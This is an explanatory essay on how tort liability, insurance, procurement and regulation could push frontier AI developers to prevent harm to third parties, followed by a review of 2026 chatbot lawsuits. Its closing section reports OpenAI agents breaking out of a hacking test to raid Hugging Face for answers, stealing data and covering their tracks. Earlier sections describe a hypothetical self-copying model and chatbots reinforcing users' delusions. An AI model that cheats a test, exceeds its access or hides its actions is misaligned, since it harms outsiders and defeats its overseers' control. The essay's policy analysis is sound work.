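# Liability, insurance, procurement and regulation as ways to make AI developers guard against harm to others

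## Why customers do not pay for every kind of AI safety

Liability, insurance, procurement and regulation can each make a company guard against harm to people who are not its customers. A few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models and are usually called frontier developers. They sell access to consumers and to businesses. A business that uses a developer's model in its own product or operations is called a deployer. Consumers and deployers pay for models that work, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the failures that hurt those buyers. But an AI system can also hurt third parties, people who are neither its developer nor its customers, and their losses do not reduce the developer's sales.

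Economists use the term externality for a cost that an activity puts on people who are not party to it, and that its price therefore leaves out. A factory that dumps its waste in a river can sell its goods for less than a cleaner rival, and its customers have little reason to object unless they live downstream. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, applies the idea to AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The harm falls on the person pictured rather than on the tool's maker or paying user. According to the review, companies have even less reason to spend on prevention when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

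*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts. The parties they considered most vulnerable to AI risks were mostly not the ones they considered responsible for dealing with those risks. For most risks, the experts held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies primarily accountable.

Buyers will pay to protect themselves. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), respondents chose between hypothetical assistant plans that differed in price and in three privacy features. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. Real subscribers might pay less than these survey answers suggest. Still, a developer can hope to earn money by offering such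 features, whereas a feature that protected only strangers would give these users nothing for their money.

### Four kinds of accident

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by who is harmed and by the size of the loss. A product accident harms the customer, and a non-product accident harms a third party. Either kind can be small or large, with "large" meaning sudden losses of more than $100 million. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has a stake in the policy debate, though the sorting itself is standard in the economics of accidents.

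| | Product accident (a customer is the victim) | Non-product accident (a third party is the victim) |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Large and rare | A company uses another firm's AI coding agent, which puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

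The table leaves out deliberate attacks and misuse, because Trout's subject is insurance and nobody can insure against harm they mean to do.

Commercial pressure is strongest in the top left cell. Models "hallucinate", meaning they present invented claims as fact, and this deters businesses from using them where mistakes are expensive. A developer that solved the problem would take customers from its rivals. Trout concludes that competition should lead to a good deal of this kind of safety spending, since such spending is hard to separate from making a better product.

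Copyright infringement harms a third party, but customers care about it too, because the copyright owner may sue the business that published the copied text. Microsoft, Adobe and OpenAI have promised to cover business customers against such claims. Harm to an outsider can therefore affect the price of an AI product if the law lets the outsider make a claim against the buyer.

In the lower left cell, the customer is the victim but has trouble judging the risk. A business cannot easily predict what a complex, fast-changing model might do once it is used across all the business's operations, and it has no record to consult for failures that have never happened. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) describes another problem, in the supply chain. It models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. Competition generally leads the downstream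 firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it does not receive all the value its safety work creates for others. If this is right, developers may underinvest even in safety that customers want.

The lower right cell combines both difficulties, because the victim is an outsider and the event is rare. Trout's example was hypothetical in 2025, but it became less so in 2026, when AI agents carried out break-ins during tests. Weil (2026) uses a similar case in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, in which a rogue model attacks a company without directly harming its own developer or user. Weil argues from this case that customer demand is too weak a signal to bring about enough investment in safety.

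### A safeguard that is worth its cost and does not sell

An invented example shows how weak that signal can be. Suppose a developer could isolate and monitor its models more tightly during testing, at a cost of $20 million a year. This would cut the annual chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage from 0.5% to 0.2%.

The safeguard cuts the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, from $50 million a year to $20 million. It saves $30 million a year and costs $20 million, so the developer should install it if everyone's gains and losses are counted.

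Suppose that 5% of the damage would fall on the developer's customers, perhaps because the model would attack some of their systems along with everyone else's. Their share of the expected saving is 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million, which is the most they would pay for the safeguard if they considered only their own losses. The other $28.5 million goes to people who buy nothing from the developer. A developer that spent $20 million and recovered $1.5 million through higher prices would be $18.5 million worse off every year.

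The general condition is short. Write *s* for the customers' share of the damage, *L* for the size of the loss, *p*₀ and *p*₁ for its yearly probability without and with the safeguard, and *C* for the safeguard's yearly cost. Customers alone will cover the cost only if

*s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* ≥ *C*.

With the figures above, *s* would have to reach two thirds.

The $1.5 million figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that customers know both probabilities and believe that the safeguard works. An accident with a yearly chance of 0.5% happens on average once in 200 years, and one with a chance of 0.2% once in 500, so no customer could tell a safer developer from a riskier one by experience. Customers also can't see the precaution from outside the company. The calculation leaves out the developer's own losses, its conscience and anything a court might order it to pay. A developer might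 well install the safeguard for one of those reasons, but not to increase sales.

Competition strengthens the incentive to skip the safeguard, because a rival that skips it has $20 million more to spend on a better model or a lower price. Safety work also takes time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Trout adds that many AI start-ups spend far more than they earn. They are more likely to fail by falling behind than because of a rare accident, so the risk of an accident weighs less in their decisions.

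The theory is more certain than the extent to which developers actually neglect rare harm to outsiders. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports of hurried tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. This evidence doesn't measure how much developers spend on safety or how much they should. Several leading developers have also voluntarily adopted safety measures, though there is little evidence yet on how well those measures work over time.

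### Where reputation does the work of the law

Sellers may need less legal pressure to make their products safe than people suppose. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) found the argument for product liability, the rule that makes manufacturers pay for harm to their customers, weak for a wide range of products. They start with a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and saves the user $100 in expected accident losses. Buyers who understand this will pay the extra $25, so the manufacturer will fit the guard even without the threat of a lawsuit.

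Real buyers know less than that, but they react strongly to bad news. In 1982 seven people died after swallowing contaminated Tylenol capsules, and the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. It recovered to 24% after the manufacturer introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. Audi's American sales dropped by 69% in the 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. There may have been no mechanical fault, which suggests that sales depend on what customers believe about safety. Volvo, by contrast, has charged a premium for its reputation for safety.

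For every dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident through a lawsuit, the two sides spend more than a dollar on average in legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of periods when product litigation grew sharply, and these found no measurable fall in accident rates. They acknowledge that one of the main studies used broad accident statistics, which could have hidden a small improvement. They conclude that liability often costs more than it is worth for widely sold products when market pressure and safety regulation are already strong.

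Much of this argument applies to the customer column of the accident table. Chatbots sell very widely, reviewers publish their error rates, and an unreliable one loses users. The argument is weaker where customers cannot see the harm. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that sales respond little when losses are small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to the product. Some harms to AI users fit that description, such as when a chatbot reinforces a vulnerable person's delusions over months of conversation.

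Market pressure to make products safe does not extend to protecting people who are not customers, whom Polinsky and Shavell call "strangers". A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison customers, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Customers also buy more pizza than they would if the price included the cost of those injuries. For both reasons, the two economists, who are sceptical about product liability, think the case for liability to strangers is stronger.

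They support the point with the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, after which Exxon's quarterly revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion. One quarter's revenue is weak evidence, since it also depends on the price of oil. Studies of share prices are a better test. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) examined 40 cases in which British authorities penalised listed companies. The authorities at that time normally announced a case only once, at the end, along with the penalty, so the researchers could subtract fines and compensation from the fall in the company's market value and treat the rest as damage to its reputation. In the 26 cases where the company had wronged customers or investors, that damage averaged 2.31% of its market value. In the 14 cases where it had wronged third parties, for example through weak controls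 on money laundering, there was no significant loss, even though the fines were slightly larger on average.

Fourteen cases is a small sample, and most of the companies were financial firms, but studies of pollution found similar results. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies which broke environmental law lost about as much market value as their legal penalties cost them, so reputation accounted for little of the loss. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

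An AI catastrophe might be frightening enough to break this pattern. Trout notes that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a backlash from the public and regulators damaged the whole American nuclear industry. AI developers have reason to fear a similar backlash. But the industry's shared reputation gives each developer only a weak motive to be careful, because a developer that ruins it bears only part of the damage and no developer can protect it alone.

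### Product requirements

If customers will not pay for the $20 million safeguard, something else has to make the developer install it. A product requirement is a safeguard, test or document that a developer must have to sell, insure or lawfully release a system. Developers already face some of these requirements. Trout, for example, describes general liability and cyber insurance as practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. Once a requirement covers every competitor, a rival can no longer gain an advantage by skipping the safeguard, because it must spend the $20 million too.

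Lawsuits, insurance, procurement and regulation could each make developers guard against harm to outsiders. An injured third party can sue the developer for compensation, which gives the developer a financial reason to prevent the injury. An insurer that would have to pay those claims can require safeguards before it offers cover, or charge more to developers that lack them. A large buyer, such as a government department or a bank, can write safety terms into its contracts and reject suppliers that do not meet them. A regulator can legally require developers to run tests, add safeguards or publish documents before they release a model.

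Safety research adds less if the law or insurers would soon force developers to do it anyway, so whether these mechanisms work matters to anyone choosing which research to fund or carry out. Suppose a foundation pays for the research behind the safeguard in the example. If insurers would have made developers produce the same safeguard two years later, the grant brings protection forward by two years and prevents $60 million of expected harm, before subtracting the safeguard's running costs. If nobody would ever have required the safeguard, and developers adopt it once it exists, the grant prevents $30 million of expected harm every year for as long as the danger lasts.

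## How a lawsuit puts a price on harm to outsiders

A lawsuit can make a developer pay for harm to people other than its customers. In the United States, such a claim usually falls under tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which a court can order compensation. State judges have made most of this law case by case, and it applies to a new technology unless a statute overrides it. No statute generally exempts software, as Dean Ball notes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Section 230, the best-known internet immunity, protects websites from claims over what their users post.

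Most accident claims allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. In the previous section's invented accident, a model breaks out during testing and does $10 billion of damage. If one of the victims is a hospital that has never dealt with the developer, its claim could fail at any of these steps.

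### Duty, and the criminal in between

The hospital could probably complete the first step, showing that the developer owed it a duty of care. American courts recognise a general duty to take care against foreseeable physical injury and property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) finds that this duty already covers frontier developers.

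A developer's duty to a victim is harder to establish when a criminal directly causes the harm. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how differently courts have treated such cases. A car dealer has no duty to check that a buyer holds a driving licence. But in 2008 Florida's highest court held that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

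A developer that let thieves copy a model able to design pathogens would be close to the anthrax case. If a model teaches a beginner to program and the beginner then robs a cryptocurrency wallet, its developer looks more like the car dealer. Much misuse will fall between the two. Ramakrishnan thinks developers should sometimes be liable for misuse, but finds it unclear how far that liability should extend.

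### Breach, and the missing standard of care

The hospital must next show that the developer was careless. Judge Learned Hand put the idea into algebra in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. A party has failed to take due care if it omitted a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so economists compare the burden with the reduction in expected loss. The safeguard in the example costs $20 million a year and cuts the expected loss by $30 million. By Hand's test, a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

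Juries seldom make this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Jurors have some idea of how a careful driver behaves, but nobody has settled how long a careful developer tests a model or how tightly it isolates one. Courts therefore look to statutes, published standards and industry practice. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law influence judges, is working on a project on *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Ramakrishnan is one of the project's two leaders.

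The hospital also has to find out what happened inside the company and find an expert to explain it. Many independent specialists used to work for the frontier developers, and Ramakrishnan suspects that a good number still own shares in them. Outside testing groups depend on the same companies for access to models, which gives them a reason not to testify.

To ease the burden, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioural malfunction" rule. Courts already let a jury infer carelessness from some accidents alone, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Under the proposal, a jury could draw the same inference when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. The hospital could then get its case to a jury by proving that the model broke into its systems, though the developer could still try to show that it had been careful.

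### Why custom rewards keeping up

Without such a rule, much depends on what other developers do. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer from the research organisation RAND, explains that courts give considerable weight to industry custom when deciding whether a defendant was careless.

Courts treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but they are not bound by it. In 1932, Hand ruled against the owner of two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts ask what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common, so a voluntary standard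 from a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology can carry legal weight.

Still, it is hard to convince a court that a whole industry is careless, especially when the witnesses who understand the technology come from that industry. If no frontier developer uses the $20 million safeguard, a developer sued for leaving it out can call witnesses to say that its testing matched every serious rival's, and it will often win. A developer that installs the safeguard pays the full cost and gains little legal protection, because it would probably have won anyway.

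Once some leading companies adopt the safeguard, the others would have a legal reason to catch up. According to the RAND primer, a developer that falls short of industry-leading practice increases its exposure to liability. Negligence law can therefore encourage companies to adopt a precaution that someone has already invented, tested and published, but it gives them much less reason to invent one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats this as a central weakness, because a duty of reasonable care requires only well-established practices and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe.

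### Causation, when nobody can trace the behaviour

To link its loss to the developer's carelessness, the hospital must show that this developer's model carried out the attack and that the attack would probably not have happened if the developer had taken proper care.

Proving whose model caused a harm often depends on records. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what the model does. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can run a private copy without creating such a log. Because plaintiffs must prove causation, developers have some reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier form of release.

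The second link is harder to prove, because no one can follow a decision through billions of numbers to see what more testing would have changed. In the example, the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 0.5% to 0.2%, so it would have prevented three out of five such accidents. That is enough for a court that asks whether the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the accident. A weaker safeguard that cut the chance only to 0.3% would have prevented two out of five. It would still prevent $20 million a year in expected damage, but if these figures were the only evidence, every victim would lose and the developer would never pay for leaving it out.

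Courts have ways around this. They can find a driver careless without explaining the driver's brain, and Ramakrishnan argues that they can likewise judge a developer's testing and release decisions without examining the inside of the model. They have also relaxed the rules of proof when applying them strictly would have defeated the claims of a whole class of deserving victims, most importantly people with cancers caused by asbestos. A federal appeals court held in 1998 that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. A hospital with strong evidence of a developer's carelessness could therefore expect some leniency on causation.

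A court must also find proximate cause, meaning that the harm was a sufficiently direct and foreseeable result of the breach. Someone else's crime can break this connection, but usually doesn't if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A longer chain of events does break it. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay, even if publishing the weights did start the chain.

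### Losses that courts do not compensate

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property well, but it seldom compensates purely financial loss, so a victim who proves everything else may still recover nothing. In a 1927 case, a dry dock had damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the Supreme Court ruled that the dry dock did not have to compensate the people who had hired the boat for the money they lost while it was out of use. In 1931, New York's highest court ruled that careless auditors did not have to compensate a lender who had relied on their report.

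The hospital could sue for injured patients and ruined equipment. A supplier that lost orders because the hospital's computers were down would probably recover nothing. Since a cyberattack often does much of its damage by interrupting business, court judgments could leave out a large part of the $10 billion.

The rule has odder results when the model does something that would be a wrong if a person did it. Suppose an AI agent given the task of keeping a shop profitable does so by defrauding a stranger. If an employee did this, the stranger could sue. But the developer did not commit the fraud, and it has no general duty to protect strangers from financial loss, so Ramakrishnan concludes that existing negligence law would leave the victim with no claim against the developer. The same gap affects a child who suffers severe distress, but no physical injury, after a chatbot's sexual messages.

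Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a new duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them. A 2023 New York decision offers some support, since it let outsiders sue an investment bank over an employee's fraud because the bank knew or should have known that the employee was a risk. For other harms, no one could realistically sue. Weil, who wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, accepts that it cannot deal with political disinformation or election interference.

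### From a claim to a price

All these obstacles lower what a developer expects to pay:

expected payment = probability of harm × probability that a claim succeeds × damages.

Suppose that victims' claims succeed 40% of the time, that the damages cover the whole $10 billion and that the developer has the money. Without the safeguard, the developer expects to pay 0.5% × 40% × $10 billion, or $20 million a year. With the safeguard, it expects to pay 0.2% × 40% × $10 billion, or $8 million. The safeguard costs $20 million but saves only $12 million in expected damages, and customers would contribute only $1.5 million, so the developer does not buy it.

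Now suppose that the developer is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for the harm whether or not it was careful, and that every victim collects in full. The safeguard cuts the developer's expected payment by $30 million, from $50 million to $20 million, so the developer buys it.

The comparison assumes that the 40% stays the same whether or not the developer installs the safeguard, as it might if courts judged by custom and no rival had one. A court that applied Hand's test perfectly would make the developer pay for all the harm if it left out the safeguard and for none if it installed it. The safeguard would then save the developer $50 million a year, more than under strict liability. Negligence is weak in the example because the courts cannot tell which precautions were worth taking.

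Strict liability also works only if the developer expects to pay for at least two thirds of the harm, the same threshold as for the customers' share. If half of the $10 billion were financial loss that no court would compensate, the safeguard would save a strictly liable developer only $15 million, and the developer would again go without it. Settlements count towards the developer's share. The RAND primer notes that defendants are often under pressure to settle, so even a claim that might fail in court may add to what the developer expects to pay.

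### Three rules compared

A victim might use any of three kinds of claim.

| | Negligence | Products liability | Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove about the developer | It took less than reasonable care | It sold or distributed a defective product | Its activity was abnormally dangerous, and the harm came from that danger |
| Does it cover an escape during testing? | Yes | Probably not | Only if a court or legislature puts AI development in this category |
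| Main difficulty with AI | No settled standard of care | Courts disagree on whether software is a product | Courts seldom apply it to common activities or to sellers of dangerous goods |

Products liability developed to protect consumers, though bystanders can use it too. Under the most common test for a bad design, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is close to negligence even though lawyers often call products liability strict. Under another test, a product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which can work badly for outsiders. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a company whose fertiliser had gone into a bomb, partly because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court that reasoned this way about AI would measure safety by the expectations of customers, whose interests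 already guide the developer.

The larger problem is that products liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan observes that it does not cover accidents with a model that a developer uses internally. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Products liability also does not cover the theft of a badly guarded model. The safeguard in the example operates during testing, so products liability would give a developer no reason to buy it.

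The third rule applies to activities that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a company that blasts with dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a tiger. Both must pay for the injuries they cause, even if they took every reasonable precaution. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) considers extending the rule to training and deploying advanced AI.

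Judges may hesitate to apply the rule to AI. They have usually refused to apply it to gun sellers, reasoning that the danger lies in using a gun, not in selling it. The American Law Institute's latest version of the rule also excludes any activity in common use, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common. A legislature could apply the rule to AI despite both objections.

### The case for strict liability

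Weil argues that a developer that profits from a risky system should also bear the costs the system imposes on others, and that it will then look for the cheapest way to reduce them. Developers know their own systems better than any judge or regulator. Strict liability would give them a reason to use that knowledge and to pay for research into new precautions. Courts would also have a simpler task, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

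Weil has since added an argument about how much of an activity people do. A lorry driver who takes a long scenic route puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court would find the driver negligent for choosing that route if they drove carefully. Likewise, Weil argues, a developer might take every known precaution and still release a model with dangerous behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. On this view, the victim could not name any precaution the developer should have taken.

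Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's conduct was impossible to foresee or prevent. This reply answers the claim that negligence law cannot cover release decisions, but a victim would still have to persuade a jury that the release was unreasonable. Strict liability would remove that requirement.

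### The case for caution

The strongest reason to hesitate over strict liability is that developers do not capture all the good their models do. Suppose a medical feature brings patients $100 million in better health each year, earns the developer $10 million and leads to $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains from the feature, but a strictly liable developer loses $20 million a year on it and withdraws it. Under negligence, the developer can keep it running. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market in this way.

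Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly while still charging for the harm. But a general subsidy would not make the medical feature worth offering, because a developer that received $25 million a year for research would still be $20 million better off without the feature. Only a payment tied to that use would change the decision, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could design such payments for a technology with so many uses.

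This objection is much weaker for the safeguard in the example. Tighter isolation during testing costs money and may take some time, but it does not deprive a patient of a useful answer. Strict liability limited to escapes from a developer's own tests would avoid most of the problem, if the developer could pay the damages.

Other critics, such as the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, worry about innovation in general. Frazier argues that the norms of AI development are too new for courts to apply tort law to it, and that differing state rules would stifle innovation and burden small developers. Weil (2025) responds to him in *The Case for AI Liability*. Liability may be worth having even if it reduces research. In Chen and colleagues' economic model of AI products, raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can make society better off, even when companies then do less research.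 In the same model, regulation can do better than liability against extreme risks. The model does not show how large either effect would be in practice.

Liability can also discourage safety research. A developer that investigates a danger creates documents that a victim's lawyers can use to prove causation or to show that the company knew of the risk, so it may prefer not to investigate. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive under both rules but considers strict liability worse in one respect, because a careful investigation no longer helps the company defend itself. The effect is especially troubling in AI, where much of the knowledge about the risks comes from the developers.

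### Developer or deployer

Economists generally want liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer can correct a flaw in a model once for everyone who uses it, while a deployer knows who its users are and what systems the model can access. For example, a bank that lets an AI agent move money can cap the size of each transfer at almost no cost, but the developer may not know the agent has access to accounts.

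Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, does the work carelessly and harms a patient. The university should pay. Making the developer pay too would discourage it from sharing its models, unless it had reason to expect carelessness. California's highest court took a similar view of physical goods in 2012, when it declined to hold the maker of a sound component responsible for a dangerous finished product. The court doubted that such a company could insure against every use of its parts.

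The AI researcher Andrew Ng goes further and would apply liability only to particular applications, not to the underlying models. That would excuse a model's developer even when the flaw was in the model and no deployer could have found it. Products liability can instead reach too many people, since it covers everyone who commercially distributes a defective product. If courts extended it to free releases, a hobbyist who built a small application on a flawed open model could be liable along with the company that trained the model.

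Under negligence, a court can examine each party's conduct and hold one or both liable. This suits a long supply chain, though it makes the lawsuit more expensive and its result harder to predict. The question of which party is liable would not arise in the hospital example, because the model escaped before any deployer had used it.

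## What lawsuits and liability bills have changed so far

Users' families brought most of the prominent lawsuits over deaths linked to AI chatbots. By 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records for the app company Veisund. The suits have led to one important ruling and several settlements. Companies also made their products safer soon after the suits began, though it is hard to tell how much the suits contributed.

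### Garcia and the question of whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide, and she alleged that defects in the app and the company's negligence had caused his death. She also sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the two founders of Character Technologies. The defendants replied that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims.

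Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 20 May 2025. According to Moen, Conway treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Google remained a defendant, although it had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app.

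UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* may go too far in treating the decision as part of a significant shift in judicial thinking. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. A trial judge's early order also does not bind other courts, and no court later settled the speech question on a full record.

If other courts follow Conway in distinguishing the app from its expressions, developers will have a stronger legal reason to add age checks and reporting tools than to change how the model talks. A missing age check is plainly a defect in the app, but a message that encourages a teenager to die might count as expression, even though it is the more direct cause of harm. The speech defence should matter less for an AI agent that breaks into a computer, because the agent has taken an action as well as produced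 text.

On 7 January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. Garcia dropped the case permanently on 15 October 2026, and three other family suits against the company ended the same month. The court record does not give the terms, so other developers can only guess how much a similar failure would cost them.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, three days before Garcia's case ended. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the company also had significant trouble earning revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

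Character.AI's bankruptcy gave state governments another way to press for safeguards. On 14 October, a coalition of state attorneys general filed a notice telling the court that any sale of the company, its product or its user data must address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The notice preserves the states' right to object to a sale but does not itself impose conditions.

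### Raine and the later suits against OpenAI

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. They also claimed that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release a model before Google did.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 reply, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The case had produced no finding of liability by late October 2026.

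Other families have since sued OpenAI. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit from June 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents allege ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

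State governments are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states did so on 14 October. Moen found no ruling in any of these cases as of 25 October.

### Did the lawsuits make the products safer?

Character Technologies and OpenAI both announced new safeguards soon after families sued them, though other people were also pressuring the companies at the time.

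| Product change | Recent lawsuit | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024: Character.AI announces pop-ups that direct users to a suicide-prevention line, and changes to its models for minors | Garcia sues the same day | National press coverage of her son's death |
| 12 December 2024: Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two parents sue in Texas on 9 December | The Texas attorney general opens an investigation on 12 December |
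| 29 September 2025: OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT | Raine's parents sue on 26 August | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven chatbot companies on 11 September, and a Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on 16 September |
| 29 October 2025: Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November | Families in Colorado and New York sue in mid-September | California enacts a law on companion chatbots on 13 October, and senators propose banning them for minors on 28 October |

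The changes came after the suits, but the dates don't show that the suits caused them. Character Technologies must have started work on its first set of new safeguards before Garcia filed, because a company can hardly design and build them in a day. It may have expected a lawsuit, or it may have been responding to the death. When it later closed open-ended chat to minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators.

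Meta's experience suggests that publicity and political pressure can be enough to make a developer change its chatbots. Meta was not a defendant in the Garcia or Raine cases, but in August 2025 Reuters reported that its internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and within about two weeks Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or suicide with teenagers.

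Still, lawsuits probably contributed to the changes, partly by creating publicity. The complaints gave journalists and politicians detailed accounts of what the chatbots had written, and Garcia and Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing. Internal company documents might show how much the threat of damages mattered, but they are less likely to become public if a case settles early.

There is also little public evidence on how well the new safeguards work. For *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried and failed to reproduce behaviour described in a suit by Kentucky's attorney general. This is mildly encouraging, but one reporter's test cannot show how the chatbot behaves over months of conversation with a vulnerable child.

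The people who died in these cases were chatbot users, whom companies already have some commercial reason to protect. The suits are therefore mainly evidence about whether the law can strengthen existing market pressure. They provide much less evidence about harm to non-users.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

At least two suits concern harm to third parties. In one, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

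In the second case, the son of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions about her.

In both suits, a criminal directly caused the harm, which raises the question of whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care. If a court finds that it did not, the court need not consider whether better safeguards would have been reasonable. If a court recognises a duty, developers will have a legal reason to look for users who may be about to hurt someone else, even though those users would not pay for the monitoring and might dislike it.

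### The break-ins of 2026

The clearest cases of harm to outsiders have come from AI agents that nobody was using as a product. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that during internal testing its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, the models were taking a test of their hacking ability and broke in to get the answers.

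OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). More details emerged at a Senate hearing on 30 September. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part and tried to steal data and cover their tracks, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the hearing.

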